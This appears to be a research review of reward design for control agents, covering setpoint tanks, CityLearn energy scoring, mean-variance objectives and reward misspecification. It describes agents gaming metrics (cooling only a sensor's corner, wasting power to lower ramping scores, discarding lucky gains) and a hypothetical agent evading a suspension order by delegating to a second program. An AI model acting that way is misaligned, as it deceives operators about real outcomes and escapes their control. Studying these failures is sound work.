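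| Weight m on over-cooling | Total discomfort (°C-hours) | Average error when too cold (°C) | Average error when too warm (°C) | Electricity used (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 384.8 |
| 3 | 195.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 373.0 |
| 6 | 315.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 352.5 |
| 12 | 399.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 338.1 |

With a weight of 3 on cold, discomfort and electricity use both fell by 3%. With a weight of 12, electricity use fell by 12%, but discomfort nearly doubled. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the residents. The reward can't be used to judge it because it has no term for electricity, only the extra weight on cold as a proxy for the electricity bill.

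The improvement at a weight of 3 should be treated with some caution. At a weight of 1, the penalty is exactly the total discomfort, so an agent that had learned its task perfectly would have the lowest discomfort possible. The 3% gain must therefore come from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test days. The larger shifts at 6 and 12 match the direction the calculation predicts and are better evidence. Nweye and Nagy designed the weights for a cooling season, and the same weights would be the wrong way round in winter, when the wasteful error is overheating.

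### Holding the reading instead of the level

An agent usually has access only to a sensor's reading of the level in a tank, not to the level itself. The experiments in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) used two small water tanks, one above the other. The agent set the voltage of a pump that fed the upper tank, and its goal was to hold a certain level in the lower one. It could work with water levels in the simulation, but on the real equipment it received noisy voltages from the sensors.

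If the reading is the true level plus an error, an agent that keeps the reading constant must change the true level by the size of the error, in the opposite direction. If the error varies by 2 centimetres, the chart shows a flat line while the true level varies by 2 centimetres. In the buffer tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, the agent would add and remove 0.2 cubic metres of liquid in response to a sensor fault, whereas a looser controller would leave the liquid alone.

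A steady drift is worse. If the sensor's reading rises by a centimetre a week relative to the water, then after 30 weeks the water is 30 centimetres lower than the chart shows, and the agent's penalty has been zero throughout. A human operator who trusted the same sensor would have made the same mistake, but the agent's perfect score might discourage anyone from checking.

The reading can also leave out part of the system. In the real version of the two-tank experiment, the upper tank could overflow, and only some of that water landed in the lower tank while the rest drained away. A penalty based only on the lower tank's level would not count the lost water.

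In all these cases the agent is only following a bad measurement. A different problem arises if it can change the reading without changing the quantity. For example, an agent might cool an office that has a temperature sensor in one corner. Cooling the whole room by 3 degrees takes 3 kilowatt-hours, and blowing cold air at the corner takes 0.1. The penalty on the reading is the same either way, so if the reward also penalises electricity use, the agent gets a higher reward by cooling only the corner. This is the metric manipulation that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It can't happen in the two-tank experiment, where the agent can change the reading only by pumping water. The risk grows as designers give an agent more ways to act. In the office, a second sensor elsewhere in the room would remove most of it.

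### Are bounded goals safer?

Some researchers recommend setpoints more broadly, as safer goals for capable AI systems than maximising a quantity. Pihlakas, who designed the homeostasis tests in *BioBlue*, argues for giving AI systems several homeostatic goals at once, each with a target and a penalty for too much as well as too little. Living things have similar goals. For example, an animal needs food, water, warmth and rest, but too much of any of them can harm it.

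Rewarding an agent for staying near a setpoint discourages it from meeting one need at the expense of another. Suppose it has 10 units of effort to divide between two needs. If the reward adds up the two amounts, every division scores 10, even one that gives everything to the first need. If each need instead has a target of 5 and the penalty is the squared distance from it, an even split has no penalty, while giving everything to one need has a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50. Once both needs are met, the agent also has no reason to look for more. Pihlakas expects such an agent to settle down after finishing its work and to accept interruption or correction more readily, because less depends on any single goal.

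This argument assumes that the designer has included everything important and set each target sensibly. Pihlakas acknowledges that a badly chosen target could do harm, as the fishery with an unreachable setpoint illustrates. The argument also assumes that pushing one objective too far makes the agent do worse on the others. The stakes are small only near the targets, because a squared penalty can't fall below zero but can grow without limit. An agent that is 100 units from a target it can't reach reduces its penalty by 199 points by getting one unit closer. Removing a deviation of 14 units from another objective would reduce it by slightly less, so the agent would neglect needs it could easily meet.

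Agents may also fail to adopt the goal that their reward describes. Both language models in *BioBlue* far exceeded their targets when they had two to maintain, even though they were penalised for overshooting.

The best-known objection, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, applies even when the agent has exactly the bounded goal its designer intended. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, gives his example of an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips and appears to have made them. The agent can't be completely certain, since it may have miscounted. It gains something by becoming a little more certain and nothing by stopping, so it keeps checking.

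Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no extra points for extra water, so its score is bounded. But if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares argues that the modest goal becomes open-ended because the broom maximises its expected score, which is the average over everything it thinks possible.

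The argument about checking assumes an agent that maximises an expected score, has no competing objective and can use more resources without penalty. *Superintelligence 12* also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI disaster project human ambitions onto machines. That may be true of some stories, but this argument doesn't depend on ambition.

A small penalty for each check can keep an agent from endlessly checking whether it has hit its target. Suppose missing the target would lose the agent 1,000 points and it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it has missed, for an expected loss of 1 point. If each check finds and corrects half of the remaining errors, the first check is worth 0.5 points, the second 0.25, and so on. Without a penalty for checking, the agent never has a reason to stop. With a penalty of 0.01 points per check, it stops after six checks. Even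 if missing the target would lose it a million points, it would stop after sixteen.

Pihlakas rejects the assumptions that extra effort has no downside and that a powerful agent should have a single objective. When an agent has several objectives, time spent checking one leaves less for the rest. This is a reasonable answer to excessive checking as long as the other objectives cover what the checking would damage. If the agent pays for its electricity but not for the land on which it builds a better measuring station, it still has no incentive to use less land.

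A tank's setpoint also has no deadline. If the goal is ten paperclips by noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect the result. But the tank's level could go wrong in any future hour, so the agent may have reason to acquire spare pumps and reserves of water for as long as it operates. However, an agent with a long future also has more to lose from drastic measures. If it seized a town's power supply to double-check this hour's level, people might shut it down, which would put the level at risk in every later hour.

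### What a deadband changes

A deadband replaces an exact target with a range, which may address the objection, depending on the kind of uncertainty the agent has.

A deadband easily handles ordinary measurement noise. Suppose a level sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and the agent keeps the reading at the setpoint. Without a deadband, the agent expects to be penalised for an average error of about 1.6 centimetres. With a deadband of 10 centimetres on each side, the true level is almost never outside the range, and the expected excess is about two ten-millionths of a centimetre. The agent would then gain practically nothing from a better sensor.

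But suppose the agent also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor has failed and the level is a whole metre off. This adds 0.0001 centimetres to the expected deviation without a deadband and 0.00009 with one. The deadband hardly matters because a large failure lies well outside any sensible range. Bostrom's argument concerns doubts of this second kind, such as false memories or a miscount. If the agent loses nothing by checking again, even an expected deviation this small is enough to justify another check. A deadband therefore stops an agent from pursuing needless precision, which is useful in a real plant, but it doesn't answer the objection.

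A designer could instead put the tolerance on the expected score, so that the agent stops once it is sure enough. Economists call such agents satisficers. If a satisficer gets a point per paperclip and has a target of 9, it meets the target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It doesn't need to check again, but its goal doesn't rule out another check either, because any plan that reaches the target is acceptable, including an extreme one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent able to modify itself could find that turning into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

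Penalising effort gives the agent a reason to stop, which neither kind of tolerance does. But the penalty has to cover work that other programs do for the agent, or the agent can avoid it by delegating. Soares points out a similar loophole in orders to suspend operations, since an agent could suspend itself while a second program it had built kept filling the cauldron.

None of this applies to an ordinary tank controller, which follows a fixed formula and can't plan to buy more sensors. The dispute is about agents that can reason about their own uncertainty and choose from a wide range of actions. So far, both sides rely mainly on argument rather than experiments.

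## Can a smoother power-demand score hide wasted energy?

Steady demand is valuable to an electricity grid, and batteries and hot-water tanks can help smooth it. But a common way of scoring steadiness can also favour a district that flattens its demand by wasting power.

A grid operator needs enough power plants and cables for the highest demand of the year, even if that demand lasts only an hour. *CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020) gives an estimate that customers could cut peaks by roughly 7% to 27%, depending on the region, by changing when they use power. Rapid changes in demand are a separate problem. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes how solar output fades in the evening and fossil-fuelled plants have to increase their output steeply to replace it. If the plants can't keep up, the operator has to cut off groups of customers in turn.

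### Ramping and load factor

CityLearn, the simulator used for the house in Austin, was first built for controlling energy storage across a whole district. It has a measure for each of these problems. If e(t) is the electricity that the district draws from the grid in hour t, then

ramping = Σ |e(t) − e(t−1)|

load factor = average load / peak load.

A district with perfectly constant demand has zero ramping and a load factor of 1. CityLearn uses 1 − load factor, so that lower is better for both measures.

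Neither measure fully captures what a grid operator cares about. Ramping adds up absolute changes, so a climb from 2 to 10 kilowatts (kW) counts as 8 kW whether it takes one hour or eight, although the one-hour climb is much harder for power plants to follow. The load factor is a ratio, so it improves when the average rises as well as when the peak falls. In the 2020 version, both measures count a district that exports surplus solar power as using zero electricity, so wasting the surplus on site would not affect the score.

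The first CityLearn Challenge, held in 2020, scored controllers on the average of five equally weighted measures: ramping, 1 − load factor, the average daily peak, the highest peak of the year and total electricity consumption. The organisers divided each measure by a baseline controller's result, so a score below 1 beats the baseline.

### Scoring better by wasting 48 kilowatt-hours

Suppose a district draws 2 kW for twelve hours and 10 kW for the other twelve, every day. It could run useless equipment to raise the low hours to 6 kW, or use a lossless storage system to move 48 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of demand each day from the high hours to the low ones. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a CityLearn run, and use the original profile as the baseline.

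| Measure | Original | Waste 48 kWh a day | Shift 48 kWh a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramping per day (kW) | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 − load factor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average daily peak (kW) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Highest peak (kW) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Electricity per day (kWh) | 144 | 192 | 144 |
| 2020 score | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

Wasting energy halves both ramping and 1 − load factor, leaves both peaks unchanged, and raises consumption by a third. The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1.33)/5, or about 0.87. The grid still needs the same capacity, and the district's customers pay for 48 kWh that give them no benefit.

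Wasting more energy improves the score further. Lower scores are better, and each extra kilowatt drawn in the low-demand hours reduces the score by about 0.03, until the district draws 10 kW around the clock. At that point the district uses 240 kWh a day, 67% more than it needs, and scores 0.73.

Shifting demand scores far better than wasting energy, so an agent with enough storage has little incentive to waste any. The incentive is stronger when storage is small. An agent that can shift only 12 kWh a day, which changes the two demand levels to 3 and 9 kW, scores 0.88. This is slightly worse than the score of the district that wastes 48 kWh, even though the agent lowers the peak and wastes nothing.

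The problem comes from giving equal weight to percentage changes in ramping and electricity use. The original district has 16 kW of ramping and uses 144 kWh a day, so 1% is 0.16 kW of ramping or 1.44 kWh of electricity. Avoiding 1 kW of ramping therefore improves the score as much as saving 9 kWh. The load factor then rewards the wasteful district a second time for the same flattening. The score makes this trade-off whether or not anyone thinks it is right, and the ratio would be different for a district with a different baseline.

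CityLearn also has a measure that would have shown the waste, the sum of squared consumption, but the challenge left it out. In the example, wasting 48 kWh raises this sum from 1,248 to 1,632, while shifting 48 kWh lowers it to 864. Squaring gives more weight to hours of high demand, so moving demand away from a peak lowers the sum, but adding demand at any hour raises it.

### How much energy a storage agent can waste

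To carry out the wasteful plan, an agent would need a way to use electricity for no benefit, such as heating and cooling a building at the same time or chilling empty rooms. Agents in the 2020 challenge couldn't do this because they could only charge and discharge tanks of chilled and hot water. The simulator calculated each building's heating and cooling needs in advance, and a backup controller overrode any action that would have left those needs unmet. A tank also couldn't release more heat or cold than its building needed at that moment.

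A storage agent can still waste some energy, because tanks leak energy over time and lose more when they charge and discharge. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues give the example of a tank that holds 60 kWh of cooling. If it leaked 1% an hour, it would lose 0.6 kWh every hour it was kept full.

Bad timing wastes electricity too, since a heat pump needs more electricity to provide the same cooling when the air outside is hot. By CityLearn's formula, chilling water to 8 °C takes about 59% more electricity when it is 35 °C outside than when it is 25 °C. An agent that charges its tanks in the afternoon to fill a dip in demand could therefore make the demand profile smoother but use more electricity, while every building stays comfortable.

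### Lower ramping with higher consumption

In the 2020 challenge, four teams submitted agents to manage groups of nine buildings in four climate zones. The baseline controller also used the tanks, charging them at night and discharging them by day on a fixed schedule. A consumption figure above 1 therefore means that the district used more electricity than it would have under that schedule, but not necessarily more than it would have used without storage. The table averages each team's results over the four zones of the final test.

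| Team | Ramping | 1 − load factor | Average daily peak | Highest peak | Electricity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pikapika | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ProtoBuds | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Learned City | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| EoRL | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

All four teams reduced ramping, the hour-to-hour change in demand, in every zone, but only the winner also used less electricity in every zone. ProtoBuds and EoRL used more in all four zones and Learned City used more in three, though the increases were at most about 5%. EoRL's agent raised the highest peak by 20% while it reduced ramping by 9%, so a district with less ramping can still need more power plants.

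ProtoBuds came second and beat the baseline only because of ramping. Its average over the other four measures was 1.007, slightly worse than the simple schedule. The winner would still have scored 0.93 without ramping.

However, the reward that trained the ProtoBuds agent had no ramping term, so the lower ramping was a by-product. *A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Kathirgamanathan, Twardowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward with a virtual price that penalised high consumption, a bonus for charging at night and a penalty for charging by day. The night bonus may explain some of the extra electricity, since it rewarded charging whether or not the building would need the stored energy, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues did not test this.

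The 2021 winner is a closer test of a volatility penalty. Khattar and Jin (2023), in *Winning the CityLearn Challenge*, built an agent that plans its storage by maximising

−|e(t) − e(t−1)| − θ(t) × e(t),

where θ(t) is a virtual electricity price for each hour of the day. The agent adjusts these 24 prices as it gains experience. In tests on one climate zone, it reduced ramping by 22% but used 0.6% more electricity than the baseline and caused 0.7% more carbon emissions. Of the eight methods compared, it had the lowest ramping and the highest electricity use. Six standard learning algorithms increased ramping by between 14.5% and 64%, yet five of them used slightly less electricity than the baseline. (Khattar and Jin suspect that those algorithms would have improved with more experience.)

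The virtual prices affect whether the planning formula favours wasting energy. In the invented district, an extra kilowatt in the low hours adds 12 kWh a day and removes 2 kW of ramping. The formula would therefore favour waste whenever the average virtual price in those hours fell below one sixth, and prices were allowed to go as low as zero. But the agent chose its prices using a different reward, the negative cube of consumption. Like the sum of squares, this reward favours moving demand but penalises every extra unit drawn from the grid.

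These results show lower ramping alongside higher energy use, but they don't show that an agent wasted energy to reduce ramping. The 0.6% increase could easily be the ordinary storage losses of a controller that smooths demand well, and it might be worth accepting for 22% less ramping, depending on what ramping costs the grid. The 2020 and 2021 scores also don't show whether any district paid more, because neither included electricity prices.

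### Adding emissions and cost to the score

*The CityLearn Challenge 2021*, from the Intelligent Environments Lab, lists six measures, with carbon emissions as the new one. It also gives a separate coordination score that averages only ramping, 1 − load factor and the two peak measures. If every kilowatt-hour causes the same emissions, the district that wastes 48 kWh now gets a total score of 0.94, which is worse than 0.87 but still better than doing nothing. Its coordination score is 0.75 because that score leaves out energy use.

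The two scores give a rough estimate of each competitor's electricity use and emissions. The winning entry scored 0.944 in total and 0.915 on coordination, so it must have averaged about 1.00 on those two measures. The fourth-placed team scored 1.130 and 1.095, so it must have averaged about 1.20. Control over storage can evidently allow a lot of extra consumption. But smoother demand wasn't hiding the waste in this case, because the team's coordination score was also worse than the baseline.

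The 2022 challenge changed the score's weighting more. According to Ruddick (2026), in *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, the electricity bill, emissions and a grid measure that combined ramping with 1 − load factor each made up one third of the score. The organisers compared each result with the same houses without batteries.

With a constant price and constant emissions per kilowatt-hour, the wasteful district would score (1.33 + 1.33 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.06, so waste would no longer improve its score. But power is often cheaper when demand is low, and sometimes cleaner. If each kilowatt-hour used in the low-demand hours had half the price and emissions, wasting 48 kWh would raise the bill and emissions by only 18%, and the score would improve to 0.95. In this example, waste improves the score whenever the bill and emissions rise by less than 25% on average.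 Adding cost and emissions to the score therefore weakens the incentive to waste energy but doesn't always remove it.

The leading 2022 entries show no sign of this trade-off. Ruddick, whose two-person team placed sixth and seventh, lists the top eight results. All eight improved on the houses without batteries in all three parts of the score. The winner cut the bill by 28%, emissions by 14% and the grid measure by 18%. The houses had solar panels and earned nothing for surplus power that the group exported, so storing midday power for the evening could both lower the bill and smooth demand.

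In the later version of the measures that Nweye and colleagues describe, ramping counts only increases in demand, since those force power plants to start up quickly. This hardly affects comparisons over a long run, because demand that ends near where it began must fall by about as much as it rises. In the invented district, waste would still halve ramping. The new version also calculates the load factor for each day, which makes no difference when every day is the same.

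A more important change is that agents can now set the power of heat pumps directly. An agent could overcool homes when demand is low, which is much closer to running useless equipment, although a reward for comfort would discourage it. Some early cooling is useful because it reduces demand later, so the district's demand profile alone wouldn't show whether the energy was wasted.

### Ramping in a 2026 reward

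Ramping is now used in the reward that agents learn from, as well as in the competition score. Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026), in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, trained storage agents to adapt quickly to unfamiliar buildings. At each step, the reward subtracts the weighted cost of electricity and the weighted sum of all changes in grid demand over a recent window.

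The window makes the ramping penalty larger than its weight suggests. If it covers 24 hourly changes, each change is penalised 24 times before it drops out of the sum. If electricity costs 0.20 per kWh in the invented district, each extra kilowatt of waste in the low hours costs 2.40 a day and removes 2 kW of ramping, which would have been counted 24 times, for a total of 48. An agent free to waste energy would gain from doing so once the ramping weight exceeded one twentieth of the cost weight.

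The agents in the experiment could only charge and discharge storage, so they couldn't use this plan. In the main comparison, the new method reached an average reward of −30 after about 70,000 steps, while an agent that started from scratch needed about 400,000. The reward combines cost and ramping, so the comparison shows faster learning but not how much of the improvement came from lower bills and how much from steadier demand.

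## Why can an agent that is penalised for variance choose a worse outcome?

The penalties so far apply to variation in a catch, a tank's level or a district's demand, and any of these can be the wrong variable to penalise. A designer might try to avoid that risk by penalising variation in the reward itself, but this can make an agent turn down a better outcome even when the reward measures exactly what the designer wants.

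Let G be the return, the total reward from one run. It differs between runs because of weather, breeding and other chance events. The mean-variance objective is

E[G] − w × Var(G),

where E[G] is the mean return over many runs and Var(G) is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from that mean. Harry Markowitz introduced the trade-off for investment portfolios in 1952. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) still adopts it as an objective for learning agents.

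### How good luck lowers the score

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain return of 0 and a gamble with an even chance of returning 0 or 10. The gamble can't leave it worse off. If the agent's score is the mean return minus w times the variance, the gamble scores 5 − 25w and the certain return scores 0. When w is above 0.2, the gamble's score is negative, so the agent takes the certain 0.

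Suppose the agent gets 10 in 90% of runs and 20 in the other 10%. The mean is 11 and the variance is 9, so with a variance penalty weight of 0.2, the score is 11 − 0.2 × 9 = 9.2. If the agent throws away the extra 10 whenever it gets 20, it always ends with 10 and scores 10. Keeping about 2.8 of the extra 10 and discarding the rest raises the score further, to 10.14.

A variance penalty treats a return far above the mean the same as one equally far below it. If the weight on variance is w, increasing a return slightly raises the score only if that return is less than 1/(2w) above the mean, which is 2.5 points at a weight of 0.2. The mean-variance objective can therefore rank an option below another that is never better and sometimes worse. Economists call such an objective non-monotone.

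A reward that divides the mean by the spread, instead of subtracting the spread, can also favour a worse outcome. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares two investments using the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation. One returns −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability and has a ratio of 0.811. The other returns −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4 and has a lower ratio, 0.802, although it does at least as well in every case. An investor who sets aside 0.9 from the 2.4 return, leaving 1.5, raises the second ratio to 0.816.

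In finance the flaw can be fairly harmless, because investors still own whatever they set aside. An agent that runs a fishery or a power grid may have no way to dispose of a surplus except by wasting it.

Černý and colleagues study a repaired version, monotone mean-variance, which scores each option as if the agent could set aside any part of its gains. In the example of 10 or 20, the score is 10.14, and the agent doesn't have to discard anything to get it. However, according to *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024), this version gives no credit for gains above a threshold. The score would be 10.14 whether the lucky return was 13 or 1,000, so the agent has no reason to waste the larger gain or to seek it.

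### Losing on purpose

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards "may actively seek to incur losses" later to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, with the rewards multiplied by ten, the agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 10. If it always chooses 10, its total return has a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. If it chooses 10 only after receiving 0, its total is always 10, with no variance. An agent that maximises the mean minus a weight times the variance therefore refuses the second 10 after receiving the first whenever the weight is above 0.2.

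The agent would also abandon this plan if it recalculated after the lucky start. It would then accept the second 10, because nothing uncertain remains. Standard learning methods assume that the best action depends on the current situation, regardless of rewards already received, and that assumption fails here.

This makes the best policy hard to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that maximising the mean under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In their proof, half of all runs end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent is given a series of numbers and must add each one to its total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if those runs also end at 0, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. That is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but can take impractically long for a long list of large numbers. For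 agents that track their total reward, they give algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the rewards. The problem is hard even with small numbers if the agent sees only the current state and the time.

Researchers have since made progress on computing optimal policies. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) claims the first method that finds the best policy for tasks with no fixed end, although the number of iterations it needs, while finite, could be very large. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses tasks of fixed length. But better optimisation doesn't fix the objective, because an agent that maximised it perfectly would discard lucky gains more reliably.

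### Certain plans that count as volatile

A designer can also penalise differences between the rewards at different steps of a run. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call this reward volatility and define it as

ν² = E[(R − J)²],

where R is the reward at a single step and J is the average reward per step. Their objective is J − wν². They had trading in mind, where a bank checks its profit every day and a large interim loss matters even if the year ends well.

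The variance of the return is provably at most ν²/(1 − γ)², where ν² is the reward volatility and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, the variance of the return is at most 100 times the reward volatility, so an agent that keeps volatility low also keeps the variance low. But low variance doesn't guarantee low volatility, just as a share price can end every day where it began after large movements in between.

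Bisi and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, because a mean-variance agent would accept a sure interim loss of 10 for a tiny gain in the total. That is a good argument if the interim loss has a real cost, such as borrowing to cover it, but otherwise the penalty discourages investment.

Suppose a fishing agent can take 5 tonnes a year for four years, or nothing in the first year and 10 tonnes in each of the next three. The catches are certain under both plans, so neither plan's return has any variance. But the second plan has a reward volatility of 18.75, and with a penalty weight of 0.2 it scores 3.75 per year, compared with 5 for the first. The agent therefore chooses the first plan and catches 10 tonnes less over the four years. In the potato field, a large penalty on changes in the harvest made waiting unattractive in a similar way.

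A larger reward for reaching a goal can make reaching it less attractive. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a safe path through a maze where each move loses 1 point and the goal gives a fixed reward. The reward volatility is 10 when the goal gives 10 points and about 36.4 when it gives 20. These figures match a path of ten moves followed by the goal. With a volatility penalty weight of 0.1, doubling the goal's reward lowers the score per step from −1 to about −2.7. An agent that wandered until time ran out would score −1 per step.

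Penalising reward volatility can also lead an agent to take on more risk. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two payments that always add up to 1. The agent chooses the average size of the first payment, and the payment's standard deviation equals that average. Choosing 0 makes both payments certain, 0 and then 1. But reward volatility is lowest at an average of 0.25, where the agent accepts uncertainty in both payments to make them more equal on average.

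Cacciamani and colleagues argue that a sequence of rewards known in advance isn't risky, however much the rewards vary. They instead compare each reward with the expected reward for that step, so the fishing agent could pause in the first year without a penalty.

This removes the penalty for planned investment but still penalises good surprises. The best policies were calculated for a small grid where each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 35, traps lose 35 and 8% of moves are random. At intermediate penalty weights, the agent could reach the goal on its fourth move but waited until the sixth, probably because random moves delay some runs. These delays keep the expected reward at step four low, so earning 35 then is a large deviation. Some of these wasted moves remained under the monotone version of the penalty.

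When the variance penalty had a high weight, the agent went straight to a trap. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this coherent, since an agent that avoided the traps for all 35 moves would also lose about 35 points. But a designer is unlikely to want an agent to choose the worst square on the grid because the result is predictable.

### When a small weight is reasonable

Variance is sometimes worth penalising even when it comes from better-than-expected results. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a factory process that deposits material on components, where the manufacturer wants as much material as possible but also wants the components to be alike.

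A more general defence is that a small variance penalty approximates ordinary caution. Economists often model a cautious person with exponential utility, (1 − e^(−cG))/c, where a larger c means more caution. The certain amount that this person would accept in place of a gamble is approximately

E[G] − (c/2) × Var(G),

so a penalty weight of w corresponds to c = 2w. The approximation is good when c is small compared with 1 divided by the spread of returns, and it is exact at any c if returns follow a normal distribution. The earlier gambles aren't normal, so the weight matters.

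| Gamble | Weight w | Mean-variance score | Certain amount a cautious person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 0.01 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 20 | 0.01 | 10.91 | 10.91 |
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 20 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 10.26 |

At a weight of 0.01, the limit of 1/(2w) is 50 points above the mean, far above any payoff in either gamble. A designer can also check whether the highest return an agent might plausibly get is below the limit.

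The check has to use the right unit. As Luo and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by a number multiplies their variance by the square of that number. If a designer switches from tonnes to kilograms and leaves the weight at 0.01, the penalty becomes as strong as a weight of 10 would have been in tonnes.

### Counting only the bad outcomes

If the problem comes from penalising unusually high returns, the obvious remedy is to penalise only unusually low ones. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies nine measures of spread, including three that focus on low returns.

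- Semivariance is the average squared shortfall below the mean, with returns above the mean counted as zero.
- Semideviation is the square root of semivariance.
- CVaR deviation is the mean return minus the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return in a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%.

Another measure is Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs. It rises with unusually high returns as well as low ones, but it doesn't square the gaps. The table shows the weight above which an agent would rather take a gamble's lowest possible result for certain than take the gamble, if the designer subtracts the weighted measure from the mean return. CVaR is calculated from the worst 10% of runs.

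| Measure subtracted | Even chance of 0 or 10 | Even chance of 0 or 100 | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Semivariance | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Semideviation | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Gini deviation | 2 | 2 | 1.11 |
| CVaR deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent penalised for semivariance can still choose a worse outcome. A larger prize raises the mean, which makes a return of 0 a larger shortfall, and the squared shortfall grows faster than the mean. With the other three measures, the size of the prize makes no difference, and a weight of 1 or less never makes an agent prefer a worse option. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) cites a result that implies this for semideviation with weights from 0 to 1.

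That ceiling also limits how cautious the agent can be. With semideviation at a weight of 1, a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss scores about −10.9, so the agent would run the risk rather than accept a certain loss of 11. If a loss of 100 means the end of a fishery, the designer may want much more protection. CVaR for the worst 1% of runs scores the same risk at −100.

But an agent that maximises CVaR alone ignores everything outside the worst runs. It is indifferent between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10. Penalising the CVaR deviation with a weight below 1 keeps the mean in the objective, which gives the agent a reason to take the gamble.

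CVaR also slows learning, because the usual method discards all but the worst runs. If the designer chooses the worst 5%, the agent learns from 50 of every 1,000 runs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another problem, "blindness to success". In the paper's maze experiment, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the target nor a guard and had the same low return. The worst runs then look the same even if a few others start to succeed, so the agent can't learn from the successes.

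*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs but caps returns at a threshold, which leaves the objective unchanged if the threshold is right. This makes better use of the data, but a return far above the cap still counts no more than one at the cap. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats wasted runs as a central weakness of the standard method.

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) warns that CVaR can become "overly conservative", but in one of its maze tasks the average success rate was 54% with CVaR and 38% with the mean alone. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were five training runs and the reported spread for CVaR was 16 points.

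No measure of risk can account for harm that the return leaves out. An agent that learned only from the worst runs would focus on disasters like the disease in the earlier fishery. But if its runs ended after fifteen years, it would still favour the constant quota, because that quota landed slightly more fish in that time, even though it wiped out the stock.

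## What have experiments with trained agents found?

Much of the case rests on worked examples and on simulated managers that follow fixed rules. A program that learns by trial and error might never find the flaws those examples show, or might find others. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They wrote rewards with known flaws, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward that each flawed one stood in for.

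### Nine flawed rewards in four tasks

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social restrictions, which have five stages. In the glucose task, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

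The proxy rewards had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

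Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The last two columns of the table show how the true reward changed with network size.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
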